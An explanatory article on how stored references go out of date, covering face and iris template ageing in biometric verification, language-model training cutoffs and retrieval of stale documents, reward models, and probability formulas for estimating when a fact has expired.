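# How Biometric Templates, Model Knowledge and Reward Models Go Out of Date

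## What it means for a stored reference to go out of date

A stored reference is a record that someone makes at one time and a system uses later to judge or answer something. Examples include a passport photograph, the text from which a language model learns, a document in a search index, and a file of votes on which of two chatbot answers people liked better. The record stays the same while the face, government or taste it describes changes. At some point the two no longer match, which researchers call staleness.

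A passport photo is the simplest example of a stored reference that goes out of date. The only biometric information on a Canadian passport's chip is a photo of the holder's face, according to the Government of Canada's *The ePassport*. At an automated gate, software turns that photo and a new picture of the traveller into templates, which are compact numerical records of a face, and compares them. The photo may be ten years old. Singapore cut the validity of its passports to five years when it made them biometric, then announced a return to ten years for adults from October 2021. The immigration authority's stated reasons were fewer renewals and more convenience, according to Biometric Update's *Security enhancements amid the biometric passport power shuffle*, and did not include how fast faces change.

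In a second case, 22 public broadcasters put questions about current affairs to four AI assistants in May and June 2025. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). The full study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, reports that Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and found that they still sometimes presented outdated information as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

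For the third case, suppose a developer pays people in 2025 to vote for the better of two chatbot answers, over many pairs. The developer uses the votes to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and in 2026 uses the scores to train a new chatbot. If the voters liked long, confident answers but users in 2026 have come to prefer short ones, the reward model still gives long answers higher scores.

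Each of the three cases involves three dates: when the record is made (time A), when the system enters service (time B) and when someone relies on it (time C). For the passport, these are the dates of the photograph, issue and journey. For the chatbot, they are the dates when its training text ends, when it is released and when the user asks a question. Developers usually test a system around time B, when the record is still fairly fresh, and people then rely on the test result for years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. The usual test before release, which scores a model on held-back portions of the same data, poorly predicted how long the models would stay effective.

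### How a language model is made

A language model acquires its stored references in stages. In pretraining, it processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the word that came next a higher probability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measure of success ignores whether a sentence is true. It also ignores when the sentence was written, so a sentence from 2015 about "the prime minister" counts as much as one from 2024. The training cutoff is the date the developer gives as the end of the text.

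Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In the most familiar method, the model writes several answers to the same request and people choose among them. A reward model learns from these choices to score the preferred answers higher. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

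Mohsin and colleagues give a simplified formula for where this process ends, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(β × reward) and β sets how strongly the reward counts. An answer that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely when β is 1 and about 20 times as likely when β is 3. A slight preference in the recorded votes can therefore become a strong tendency in the policy. Mohsin and colleagues note that voters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model can go out of date because people's preferences change or because the policy starts to write answers unlike any that the voters saw.

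The model's internal numbers don't change after training ends. Retrieval supplies newer material by searching for documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input. But these documents are stored references too, and can go out of date. When asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The EBU found that its source was a BBC article from 2006.

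Search does little to keep out outdated documents, because it ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store with two notes, one that puts a service on port 8000 and a later one that puts it on port 8080. Both notes match a question about the port equally well, and the ranking doesn't indicate that the second is current. An old document can also lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without the document, an effect that *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines.

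### Staleness and its near neighbours

A stored reference is stale if it was correct when recorded but no longer matches what it describes. Researchers can apply this definition mechanically in simple settings. For example, *When Memory Lies* (2026) studies software agents that remember a grid of safe and dangerous cells, where a remembered entry is stale exactly when the cell's current type differs from the stored one.

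In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a fact about the world has drifted if the answer on record at the model's cutoff differs from the answer on record at a fixed later date. This label depends only on the fact and the two dates, so it applies even if the model never learned the old answer.

Some wrong answers were already wrong at the model's cutoff, so they are not stale in the strict sense. Elbadry and colleagues use the example of a team that had coach A until 2020, B until 2023 and C from then on. Someone asks in 2026 who the coach is. If a model with a 2022 cutoff names B, its answer is stale, because B was the coach when its text ended. If it names D, who appears nowhere in the team's history, it has probably made the name up, though the history could also have a gap. If a model with a 2024 cutoff names B, it has failed to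 give the newer answer, because C was already the coach when its text ended and still is.

Training text also contains claims that were never true, which a later training cutoff does not correct. Mohsin and colleagues estimate that these make up 2–3% of the claims in common collections of web text.

Random measurement noise makes two photographs of the same face, taken a minute apart, produce slightly different templates. These differences go in either direction and tend to average out over many pictures, whereas ageing makes the match steadily worse.

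It can be hard to tell from a short run of failures whether the stored reference is out of date or the check itself is faulty. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a Spot robot made six visits to each of eight places where it remembered an object, then six more after the researchers had removed the objects. The robot's checking software rejected all 48 views with the objects gone, but at three of the places it had also rejected all six views with the object, a blue chair, in plain sight. A rule that discarded every outdated memory also discarded valid memories of the blue chair in 18 of the 48 trials with the object present. More visits would not have helped much, since averaging only removes errors that vary from one look to the next, and the detector missed the chair every time at those three places.

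Guan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change that lower a medical model's accuracy. In covariate shift, the patients change but the right answer for any given patient does not, as when a clinic uses a model trained on elderly people to diagnose younger ones. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes, for instance because new guidelines assign a different diagnosis to the same symptoms and test results. Only concept shift makes what the model learned out of date, since under covariate shift what it learned is still true but covers too little about the patients it is now used on.

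A change in the share of patients who have a disease falls between the two. If a test result is four times as frequent in sick people as in healthy ones, a person with that result has a 31% chance of being ill when 10% of patients have the disease, and a 50% chance when 20% do. The test works as before, but the disease rate built into the model's estimates is out of date.

Whether a stored reference has gone out of date depends on what it describes. A passport photo records a person's face. Installing a new camera at the passport gate changes the input, but the photo is still as good a likeness as it was. After ten years of ageing, the photo is out of date because the face has changed, even though it belongs to the same person.

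### The probability that a fact has expired

A system that holds a record usually cannot see whether the world has moved on, so the practical question is how likely that is. Mohsin and colleagues define the staleness of a fact *f* as a conditional probability:

P(*f* is outdated at the time of the question | *f* was true at the cutoff)

The condition after the bar excludes claims that were false from the start. The probability is close to zero for a mathematical theorem and well above zero for the name of the US president, and it grows with the time since the cutoff. In fast-moving fields, it can reportedly exceed one half within months. The same definition works for a document or any other dated claim if the cutoff is replaced by the date the claim was recorded.

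Putting a number on it requires a change rate: how often a fact of a given kind changes, in changes per year. Elbadry and colleagues take a formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last:

probability of staleness = 1 − exp(−rate × elapsed years)

The formula's only assumption is that a change is equally likely in every short stretch of time, however long the present state has lasted. If we divide the elapsed time *t* into *n* equal pieces, the chance of no change in one piece is about 1 − rate × *t*/*n*, and the chance of no change in any of them is that number raised to the power *n*. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches exp(−rate × *t*), so the chance of at least one change is 1 − exp(−rate × *t*).

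A post that changes hands every four years on average has a rate of 0.25 changes per year. The probability of no change in two years is exp(−0.25 × 2), or 0.607, so the probability that the recorded name is out of date by then is about 39%. This is lower than 0.5, the average number of changes in two years, because some two-year periods contain more than one change. For a fact that changes once in fifty years on average, a rate of 0.02, the probability after two years is about 4%.

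| Changes per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 39% | 71% | 92% |
| 1.39 (half outdated in six months) | 75% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The assumption fails badly for offices with fixed terms. Suppose a president serves exactly four years and cannot stand again. Two years after inauguration day, the formula gives a 39% chance that a record made that day is out of date, but the true chance is close to zero because only death or resignation would have made it wrong. If a record is made one month before the handover and used one month after it, the formula gives 4%, although the record is certainly wrong. A system that has the electoral calendar should use it instead of the formula.

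Posts without fixed terms raise a different difficulty, because their turnover rates are unstable. In *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, Lawless (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Burnham took office in July 2026, two years after Keir Starmer's landslide, as the seventh prime minister since 2016. Seven holders means six handovers in ten years, or 0.6 per year. Between Margaret Thatcher's arrival in 1979 and the middle of 2016, there were four handovers in 37 years, or about 0.11 per year. The older rate implies a 19% chance of a change within two years and the recent rate implies 70%, so the estimate depends heavily on how far back one counts.

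A fact with no recorded change is even harder to handle. Its estimated rate of change is zero, so the formula gives it no chance of ever going stale. This is wrong for a company that has had only one chief executive, because the company could still appoint another.

The formula also counts changes, but users care whether the current answer differs from the stored one. A record from 2020 that names Donald Trump as US president was wrong for the four years of Joe Biden's term and is right again now. Changes can also come close together. Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour leader on a Friday and as prime minister the following Monday, so a system that stored the holder of each office acquired two errors within four days. Unlike offices, faces and tastes change gradually, so judging when a record of them has expired requires measuring how far they have changed since it was made and deciding how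 much change is too much.

### Scoring a detector of staleness

A staleness detector, whether it comes from this formula or from a trained program, gives each record a score. The scores are useful if outdated records tend to score higher than current ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen outdated record scores above a randomly chosen current one, with ties counting as half.

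Suppose two outdated facts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two current ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, the outdated fact scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The constant-rate formula also got 0.5 when Elbadry and colleagues applied it to facts with no earlier change, because it gave them all the same score.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector halved every probability it produced, its AUROC would stay the same, but anyone who took the probabilities at face value would check far too few records. AUROC can also hide ageing in the detector itself. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but the risks they predicted drifted away from the rates at which patients developed the injury.

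## How face templates age and how they are renewed

The software at an airport gate only measures how similar a traveller's face is to their passport photo, so somebody has to set a threshold beforehand for how much similarity is enough. As travellers age, the measured similarity falls, and some eventually no longer meet the threshold.

### From two photos to a decision

Verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. It begins with enrolment, when an official or a device takes the first picture and stores it as a photo or a template. Later, a camera takes a second picture of the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the remaining steps. Software extracts a template from each picture, a comparator turns the two templates into a similarity score, and the system accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. The system's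 owner chooses the threshold.

Face recognition programs score pairs of photographs on different scales, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same program gives other pairs. *Face Recognition*, by NIST's Patrick Grother (2026), gives the results of several programs on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 program from Idemia gave the pair a score of 6,803.72 and a 2025 program from Paravision gave it 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match.

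The system makes a false non-match when it rejects two pictures of the same person, and a false match when it accepts pictures of two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR), which some studies call the false accept rate, is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above it.

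Suppose ten people return to a gate soon after enrolment and score 92, 88, 85, 81, 79, 76, 74, 71, 68 and 63. With a threshold of 60, the gate accepts all ten. Some years later, ageing has taken 10 points off every score. The two lowest are now 58 and 53, so the gate rejects two people in ten. After another 10-point loss, it rejects six. The second loss equalled the first but caused twice as many new rejections, because by then more people had scores just above the threshold.

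The owner could lower the threshold, but this would let in more impostors. Suppose that ten impostors score 12, 18, 22, 25, 30, 34, 38, 41, 47 and 55, and that such scores stay the same over the years.

| Threshold | FNMR, fresh photos | FNMR, 10 points lost | FNMR, 20 points lost | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

A better program avoids this trade-off by moving the two groups of scores further apart. To accept the Lennon pair, a 2014 NEC program would have needed a threshold that also lets through one stranger in 500. With the Idemia and Paravision programs, fewer than one stranger in two million would pass.

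### Separating the average trend from each person's own

To measure how fast scores fall, researchers need many pictures of the same people taken over many years. For a long time, public collections were too small. FG-NET, which many early studies used, has 1,002 pictures of 82 people. Police forces have far more pictures because they photograph the same people at repeated arrests.

Even with enough pictures, plotting every score against the time since enrolment and drawing one line through all the points can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the police photograph one man again 1 and 3 years after his first mugshot, and he scores 70 and 66. They photograph a second man again after 8 and 10 years, and he scores 86 and 82 because his face is easier for the software to recognise. Both men lose 2 points a year, but the best line through all four scores rises by about 2 points a year, as if faces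 became easier to recognise with time.

Mixed-effects regression avoids this mistake by giving each person a separate line:

score = (average start + personal difference) + (average slope + personal difference) × years + scatter

The two averages are the fixed effects, which describe the population. The random effects are the personal differences in how high someone's scores start and how fast they decline. The scatter is whatever remains, such as the effect of a bad picture. The model assumes that the personal differences follow a common distribution, so it pulls the line of someone with few pictures towards the average. Grother recommends the method because simple regression ignores which scores belong to which person. Researchers also use it on irises, though they dispute whether irises age enough to matter.

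### Mugshots over a decade

In *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (2017), Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain applied this method to two collections of police mugshots. The sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, took the larger set between 1994 and 2010. It had 147,784 pictures of 18,007 people, an average of eight per person over 8.5 years. The other set, from the Michigan State Police, had 82,450 pictures of 9,572 people. Everyone was at least 18 in their first picture.

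The researchers compared each person's first mugshot with all the later ones, using two commercial programs, A and B. They ran B only on the Michigan mugshots because its developer had trained it on the Florida ones. Each year, program A's scores fell by an average of 0.143 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread) in Florida and 0.108 in Michigan. At those rates, the average score drops by one standard deviation in 7.0 years in Florida and 9.3 years in Michigan. The same drop took 9.7 years with program B.

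At a threshold that falsely accepts one stranger in 10,000 (0.01%), Deb and colleagues estimated that 99% of people's scores stayed above the threshold for 10.5 years with program A and 8.5 years with program B. Both estimates assume pictures of average quality. Without an adjustment for quality, program B's figure was only 5.5 years, so a study that doesn't account for picture quality can make a program look much more sensitive to ageing than it is.

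An earlier study by Best-Rowden and Jain used the same Florida mugshots with an older version of program A, and the 99% figure lasted only 6.5 years. The newer version's scores fell slightly faster, but its 99% figure lasted four years longer because it separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs more cleanly and could use a lower threshold. How long a template stays usable therefore depends on how far its scores start above the threshold as well as how fast they fall.

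The 10.5-year figure describes people's trend lines, and the scores of single pictures scatter around those lines. Someone whose line has just reached the threshold will fail about half the time, and some people with higher lines will sometimes fail too. If the scores followed bell curves, the variances that Deb and colleagues report would imply that about 2% of single comparisons fail at 10.5 years. This estimate is rough because the real scores did not fit bell curves well.

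People's scores also fall at quite different rates. By the same rough estimate, the scores of about two thirds of the people in the Florida set fell by between 0.08 and 0.20 standard deviations a year. Program A gave two mugshots of one person, taken at ages 19 and 25, a score of 0.41. The threshold was 0.49, so the program would have rejected that person after six years.

With both programs, scores fell faster for white people than for black people, with no clear difference between men and women. Average scores were lower for women with program A and for white people with program B. Deb and colleagues think the likely reason for this difference is that the developers trained the programs on different mixes of faces. If so, a result for one program may not hold for another, and the study needs repeating as programs change.

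### Longer gaps and younger faces

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that the agency switched its verification test that year to a set of mugshots spanning 17 years, to measure ageing better. The new set also had more reliable identity labels, which substantially lowered the measured false non-match rates. If a clerk files a photo under the wrong name, a program that correctly rejects it appears to have wrongly rejected a photo of the right person. Researchers studying ageing can mistake such filing errors for changes in the face.

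NIST has also measured ageing in searches, where the system compares a picture with everyone in a database, without a claimed identity to check. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest mugshots of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million newer ones, taken up to 18 years later. The more accurate programs made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate programs made after four. For every program, a longer gap between pictures reduced accuracy considerably more than a larger database (up to 12 million people).

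By 2023, the best programs made so few errors on ordinary mugshots that NIST's ranking had separate categories for photos taken many years apart. Idemia's program correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the main mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NEC ranked first on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, and CloudWalk ranked first on border photos taken at least 10 years apart.

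In his 2026 talk, Grother still lists long-term ageing among the main remaining causes of error, along with very poor pictures, children and injuries. He also gives conditions under which a search with a recent leading program will always succeed. One is that the stored photo is no more than "X years old", but he doesn't specify X.

Template ageing is hard to fix partly because its effect depends on how old the person is. In this field, ageing means the time between two pictures, while age means how old someone is in a picture. A photo taken at 13 and used at 23 has aged as long as one taken at 40 and used at 50, but the younger face has changed far more. Many published tables cover age but not ageing. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, for instance, summarises how the two error rates of verification programs vary by age, sex and race. A program could do equally well on people of 20 and 60 in such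 a table and still fail when two pictures of the same person are taken ten years apart.

Grother reports a test that varies both age and the time between photos. It used border-crossing photos, with 1.6 million people in the database and 3.8 million searches, balanced by sex, age group and a time gap of 10 to 15 years. A 2024 program from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had enrolled in their early teens and came back ten years later. It did best on people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. A 2023 program from Panasonic was also less accurate on teenagers, but its errors rose only slowly as the gap grew from 10 to 15 years. Some programs did much better than Clearview's.

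These miss rates do not apply to a passport gate, because searches need a much stricter threshold. A search of 12 million faces has 12 million chances of a false match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka calculate that keeping false alarms to about one search in 400 requires a false match rate of about one in 5 billion comparisons. A gate compares each traveller with only one photo, so its owner can accept a far higher rate, and a pair of pictures that fails in a search may well pass there.

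The figures for teenagers, however, limit the conclusions we can draw from the older mugshot studies. Deb and colleagues included nobody under 18, so their figure of 10.5 years can't be used to estimate the useful life of a child's passport. Singapore's return to ten-year passports applied to adults.

### Drift counted in bits

Smart cards have little memory and computing power, so some systems reduce a face to a short string of ones and zeros. The system can easily compare two strings by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 0110 and 0011 differ at two positions. A larger distance means the faces are less similar, so ageing shows up as a rise in the distance between a person's old and new strings.

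In *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025) measured this rise on about 16,000 photos from AgeDB, a public collection with verified ages. A neural network turned each photo into a long list of numbers. A standard statistical method then reduced the list to the 64 or 128 combinations of those numbers that varied most across faces, and a rotation adjusted them so that rounding would lose as little information as possible. Rounding then turned each positive number into a 1 and every other number into a 0.

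The collection had 566 people with photos from at least three different ages. For each of them, the researchers compared every pair of photos and fitted a line:

distance = *a* + *b* × years between the photos

Ten times *b* is the drift in bits per decade. The median person's drift was 1.357 bits for the 64-bit templates (95% confidence interval 1.109 to 1.658) and 2.571 bits for the 128-bit templates (2.049 to 3.140). This drift is slow. If two unrelated 64-bit templates differ at about half their positions, they are about 32 bits apart, and the median person's template would drift less than a twentieth of that distance in ten years.

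As a share of their length, 64-bit and 128-bit templates drift at almost the same rate, 2.1% and 2.0% per decade. Ganmati and colleagues conclude that shorter templates are more stable, but that holds only if both lengths use the same threshold in bits. Using the same threshold would make little sense, because unrelated 128-bit templates differ by about twice as many bits as unrelated 64-bit ones. The 128-bit templates also had lower error rates in every age group.

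Even the medians call for caution. A person with three photos has only three pairs, so one bad photo can tilt the whole line. The AgeDB photos were taken under uncontrolled conditions, and pictures taken decades apart may differ in camera and lighting as well as in the face. The researchers fitted a separate line for each person and left a mixed-effects analysis for later.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its introduction gives the drift as about 1.06 and 2.27 bits. According to the text, people over 50 had the most errors, but in the results table people under 30 did. In the same table, the system accepts fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 1%. That would be worse than guessing, and it is hard to reconcile with the table's error rates of 2–5% at the point where both kinds of error are equally common. The study is reasonable evidence that binary templates drift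 slowly, but a poor basis for setting an expiry date to the nearest year.

### Renewal by date and by score

According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, the only way to limit the effects of ageing is to take a new picture on a fixed schedule, as with passports. Ganmati and colleagues suggest renewing binary templates every five to ten years and storing a few extra bytes that allow the system to correct the bits most likely to flip. A fixed schedule is simple, and the owner does not have to monitor anyone's scores. But it gives everyone in a group the same renewal date, although some faces change more than twice as fast as others.

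Better software can postpone the date, as it did for the Florida mugshots, so Grother urges owners to replace old programs regularly. A new program usually needs to make its own templates, so the owner must have kept the photos. Any future program can read the photo on a passport chip, but if a card holds only a 64-bit template, the cardholder has to come back for a new photo.

Renewal is also an opportunity for fraud. Grother describes an attack in which two people blend their faces into one picture, called a morph, that resembles both. One of them submits it with a passport application, and the other can then travel on the passport. The attack works where a country accepts photos that applicants supply themselves, so a passport office can prevent it by taking the new photo itself. Software that inspects only the submitted picture can detect the kinds of morph it was trained on, but performs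 poorly on new kinds. Comparing the picture with a live image of the traveller works better across different kinds of morph.

A system that people use often could instead record each person's scores over time and ask for a new picture, taken under supervision, to renew the template once the trend comes close to the threshold. Someone whose face changes quickly might need a new picture after four years, and someone else after fifteen. Ganmati and colleagues plan to compare this approach with renewal by date but have not yet done so.

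Noise makes ageing hard to detect from a person's scores. In the Florida data, one year of ageing lowered the average score by 0.14 standard deviations, while a person's individual scores scattered around their own trend line by about 0.54. One low score is therefore weak evidence of ageing. If the scatter is independent from picture to picture, averaging the scores from about 15 pictures reduces it to the size of one year's decline. A system at an office door collects that many in a few weeks, but a passport gate may photograph the same traveller only twice a year. The system also has to record failed attempts by the right person. If it keeps only the scores of people it let in, it loses the lowest ones and underestimates the decline.

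### Updating a template automatically

Some systems renew a template automatically, using the pictures they accept. *Temporal Analysis of Adaptive Face Recognition* (Akhtar, Rattani and Foresti, 2014) describes the most common method, self-training. The system starts with one or more enrolled pictures of a user. When it matches a new picture to that user, it uses the picture to update the template, and it compares later pictures with the updated version. It can update the template after each accepted picture or after collecting a batch.

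Akhtar and colleagues tested updating with VeriLook, a commercial program, and found it a simple and effective way to keep up with ageing. But the two collections they used were small. FG-NET has 82 people, and only 317 people in MORPH have five or more pictures over at least five years, according to Deb and colleagues. The method also depends on regular use, as at a cash machine. The system may reject someone who returns after fifteen years, and a rejected picture never updates the template.

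A simple update rule takes a weighted average:

new template = (1 − α) × old template + α × accepted picture

The number α sets how fast the template changes. At 0 the template never changes, and at 1 each accepted picture replaces it completely. The rule works well as long as every accepted picture shows the right person, but the only evidence for that is the system's own decision to accept the picture.

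A single false match can eventually lock a user out. Suppose a template is one number instead of hundreds. Anna's pictures and her template are both at 0, while Beth's pictures are usually at 6. α is 0.3, and the system accepts any picture within 5 of the template, so it normally rejects Beth. One day, in poor light, Beth's picture comes out at 4.8 and the system accepts it. Anna's template moves to 0.3 × 4.8, or 1.44. Beth's ordinary pictures are now only 4.56 away, so the system accepts those too, and each one moves the template closer to her. After five more visits by Beth, the template is at 5.2 and the system rejects Anna.

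Anna could have prevented this by using the system twice right after the mistake. Those visits would have brought the template back to 0.7, and Beth's next ordinary picture would have been too far from it. An account is therefore more exposed when its owner seldom uses it.

Full replacement makes the takeover faster. The first mistake moves the template to 4.8, Beth's next visit moves it to 6, and Anna is locked out. Other systems add new pictures and keep the old ones. If such a system compares each visitor with the closest stored picture, Anna can still get in, but so can Beth until the wrong picture is removed.

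A common-sense precaution is to require a closer match for updating the template than for entry. If the system in the example learned only from pictures within 3 of the template, Beth's lucky picture would have let her in once without changing the template. However, the system would also ignore the pictures in which Anna has changed most, which are the ones it most needs. Akhtar and colleagues mention two alternatives. A person can check the labels before the system learns from them, or two kinds of biometric can update each other, as when a fingerprint match confirms that a new face picture belongs to the right user.

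False matches are also more likely between some people than others. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people, and twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022. A random stranger would almost never pass a phone's face check, but the owner's sister may pass it repeatedly.

Watching for falling scores would not catch the takeover either, because Beth's scores rise with every visit as the template moves towards her face. Scores from accepted pictures alone would suggest that the template had improved, and the first sign of trouble would be Anna's rejection.

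## Whether iris and fingerprint templates age

Engineers long believed that the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, did not change as faces do. *Iris Recognition Under Biologically Troublesome Conditions* (Trokielewicz, Czajka and Maciejewicz, 2018) traces this belief to two patents. In 1987, Flom and Safir described the main features of the iris as extremely stable over many years. In 1994, John Daugman called its pattern "essentially immutable over a person's life". Sellers then promised "only a single enrollment in a lifetime".

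An iris system photographs the eye in infrared light, finds the inner and outer edges of the iris, and unrolls the ring between them into a rectangle. In Daugman's method, filters turn the iris texture into a string of bits, and the system compares two strings by their Hamming distance, here the share of bits that differ. This distance is near 0 for two good pictures of the same eye and about 0.5 for pictures of two different eyes.

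The pupil widens in dim light and squeezes the iris around it. The software stretches the image of the iris back to a standard width, but this doesn't fully undo the distortion. Two pictures of the same eye taken a minute apart can therefore match poorly if the light has changed.

Whether such a mismatch counts as ageing depends on the definition. The standards body ISO defines reference ageing as a change in error rates against a fixed stored reference. Changes over time in the body, in how people present it, or in the sensor and other equipment can all cause it. *IREX VI*, a 2013 report for NIST by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, uses a narrower definition that counts only irreversible changes to a healthy iris or the surrounding anatomy that make distances grow steadily with time.

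### The Notre Dame studies

In *Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, Baker, Bowyer and colleagues tested whether an iris template lasts a lifetime. At the University of Notre Dame, they photographed 23 people (46 irises) with one camera in one studio from 2004 to 2008, and removed by hand any images in which the iris was blurred or badly covered. They then compared pairs of pictures taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart.

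The study used three matchers, programs that compare two pictures. At every practical threshold, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was higher when the pictures were taken a long time apart. It rose by about 150% with IrisBEE, a research program, 70% with VeriEye, a commercial one, and 40% with Cam-2, from the University of Cambridge. A few unusual eyes could not explain the rise, because the average match got worse for 42, 41 and 38 of the 46 irises, respectively, and chance alone would give about 23.

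The researchers looked for other causes. Nobody had started or stopped wearing contact lenses, and eyelids covered about as much of the iris in later years as in earlier ones. In an earlier report on the same data, *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse* (2011), Baker, Bowyer and colleagues also ruled out changes in the camera. They accepted that the general pattern of an iris may last for life, and questioned only whether it continues to match as well.

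Their check on pupil size was weaker. They tested whether the irises with the largest growth in pupil differences also had the largest decline in scores, and found a correlation of only 0.217. If the 46 irises were independent, a correlation that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, so changes in pupil size may have contributed to the decline. The check would also miss a change in the room's lighting that altered everyone's pupils by the same amount, which could have caused the whole decline without producing any correlation.

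A later Notre Dame study, by Fenker and Bowyer, drew press coverage for reporting a 153% rise in the false non-match rate (FNMR) over three years. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the rate rose from 9.6% to 24.3%. Both rates are far too high for a working border gate, which suggests that many of the images were poor. In Scientific American's *Aging Eyes Hinder Biometric Scans*, Bowyer said the lifetime claim was "now proven to be false". The article also reported that false matches rose from 1 to 2.5 in 2 million, but the errors that had increased were rejections of the right person.

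### NIST's reply from border crossings

Government agencies asked NIST to resolve the contradiction. Tabassi and colleagues obtained the logs of NEXUS, a programme in which frequent travellers cross the Canadian border by looking into an iris camera. Their main estimate comes from 7,876 people who had each used the system at least 40 times over four to nine years. They used mixed-effects regression and found that the average distance rose by 0.0000008 a day, or about 0.003 in ten years.

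By comparison, one person's distances typically vary by 0.04 from visit to visit, and ageing at the measured rate would take more than a century to add that much. Enrolling on one model of camera and crossing at another adds 0.05. Roughly as many people had falling distances as rising ones. Tabassi and colleagues again found no widespread ageing in a second collection, which held 3.5 million images of 622,464 people taken over about six years.

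They also ran eight newer matchers on the Notre Dame images and saw the same rise in errors with time. But in the images from 2008 to 2010, fewer than a third of the people accounted for the errors, and pupil sizes had shifted from one semester to the next. When the researchers corrected each distance for the difference in pupil size, most of the ageing effect disappeared. In *IREX VI*, a 2015 reply to critics, Grother, Matey and Quinn argue that changing the room's lighting could have produced the 153% rise within minutes.

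### Why the estimates differ

The dispute is partly about what counts as ageing. Notre Dame measured every increase in errors, whatever its cause, while NIST left out reversible changes, such as those in pupil size. Both results could therefore be correct, as the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* acknowledges. Grother and colleagues object that the broad definition counts even a blink as ageing, and that the public took the Notre Dame findings to mean that irises themselves decay.

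The two sides also disagree about the numbers. Bowyer's 2014 talk, *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, gives a rise in distance of 0.000035 a day from a simple regression, and 0.000014 a day when the regression includes the difference in pupil size.

A separate set of images from Warsaw gives a figure in the same range. Trokielewicz (2018), in *Linear Regression Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, fitted 29 regression models to 583 images of 58 irises, taken up to nine years apart. Elapsed time was statistically significant in every model. The distance rose by 0.007 a year with two of the three matchers, after adjustment for pupil size and some measures of image quality.

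| Images or logs | Adjusted for pupil size | Rise in distance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame (Bowyer) | no | 0.13 |
| Notre Dame (Bowyer) | yes | 0.05 |
| Warsaw (Trokielewicz) | yes | 0.07 |
| NEXUS (Tabassi and colleagues) | yes | 0.003 |
| NEXUS (Grother and colleagues) | no | none detectable |

In Bowyer's simple model, distances start at an average of 0.127. A rise of 0.13 would bring the average close to 0.27, the threshold NEXUS used, and the system would reject people constantly, whereas a rise of 0.003 would hardly be noticeable.

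Pupil size explains much of the gap but not all of it, since Bowyer's adjusted figure is still about 18 times NIST's. Bowyer argues that the adjustment itself hides some ageing. Pupils shrink slowly over a lifetime, so a regression that includes both pupil size and time may attribute part of the effect of time to pupil size. Grother and colleagues tested this on the NEXUS logs. Over a decade, lifelong shrinkage changed the ratio of pupil to iris by 0.014, while the ratio varied by 0.047 from visit to visit. When they left pupil size out of the model, the ageing estimate got smaller, though it should have grown if Bowyer were right.

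Bowyer's stronger criticism is that the NEXUS logs contain only successful matches. A traveller whom the system rejects can try again until accepted, so the worst scores are missing. Grother and colleagues answer that cutting off the Notre Dame scores at the same threshold lowers the estimated ageing rate by only 15%. They add that someone whose iris was ageing would show rising distances before the first permanent rejection. But a traveller who gives up and joins the ordinary queue leaves no further records. NIST also chose people with at least 40 successful uses over at least four years, which favoured those for whom the system worked. The logs are good evidence about typical users but less so about the few whose eyes change quickly.

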